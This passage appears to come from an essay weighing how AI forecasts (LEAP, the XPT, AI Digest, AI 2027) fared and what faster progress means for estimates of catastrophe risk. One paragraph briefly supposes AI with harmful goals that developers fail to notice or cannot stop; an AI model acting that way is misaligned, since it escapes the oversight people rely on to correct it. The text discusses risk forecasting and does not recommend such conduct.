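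Faster progress also leaves people less time to prepare. LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress to 2030 as with slow progress, so a panellist who becomes convinced that progress will be rapid has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

Knowing how fast AI will advance is not enough to know whether it will be safe. Two people can agree that AI will surpass every human expert in 2028 and still disagree about whether it will have harmful goals, whether its developers would notice and whether anyone could stop it. None of the scored forecasts covered those questions. A forecaster whose P(doom) was low mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away should have raised it a great deal over the last two years. One who was confident that developers will learn to control AI has no reason to abandon that confidence because of a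 benchmark score, but may have reason to because developers have less time to learn.

Two of the misses concern how society reacts. The AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did, and AI 2027 also overestimated public attention. Someone whose P(doom) is low because they expect an alarmed public to force governments to act may be making the same mistake. But a survey question about the most important problem can miss a large increase in concern, because people who worry about AI may still name the cost of living.

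More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, but both groups thought an AI catastrophe by then so unlikely that its absence would hardly favour either. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2030, so this question could better show which group forecast more accurately. A "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one on the arrival of AGI, but it wouldn't show how dangerous AGI is.
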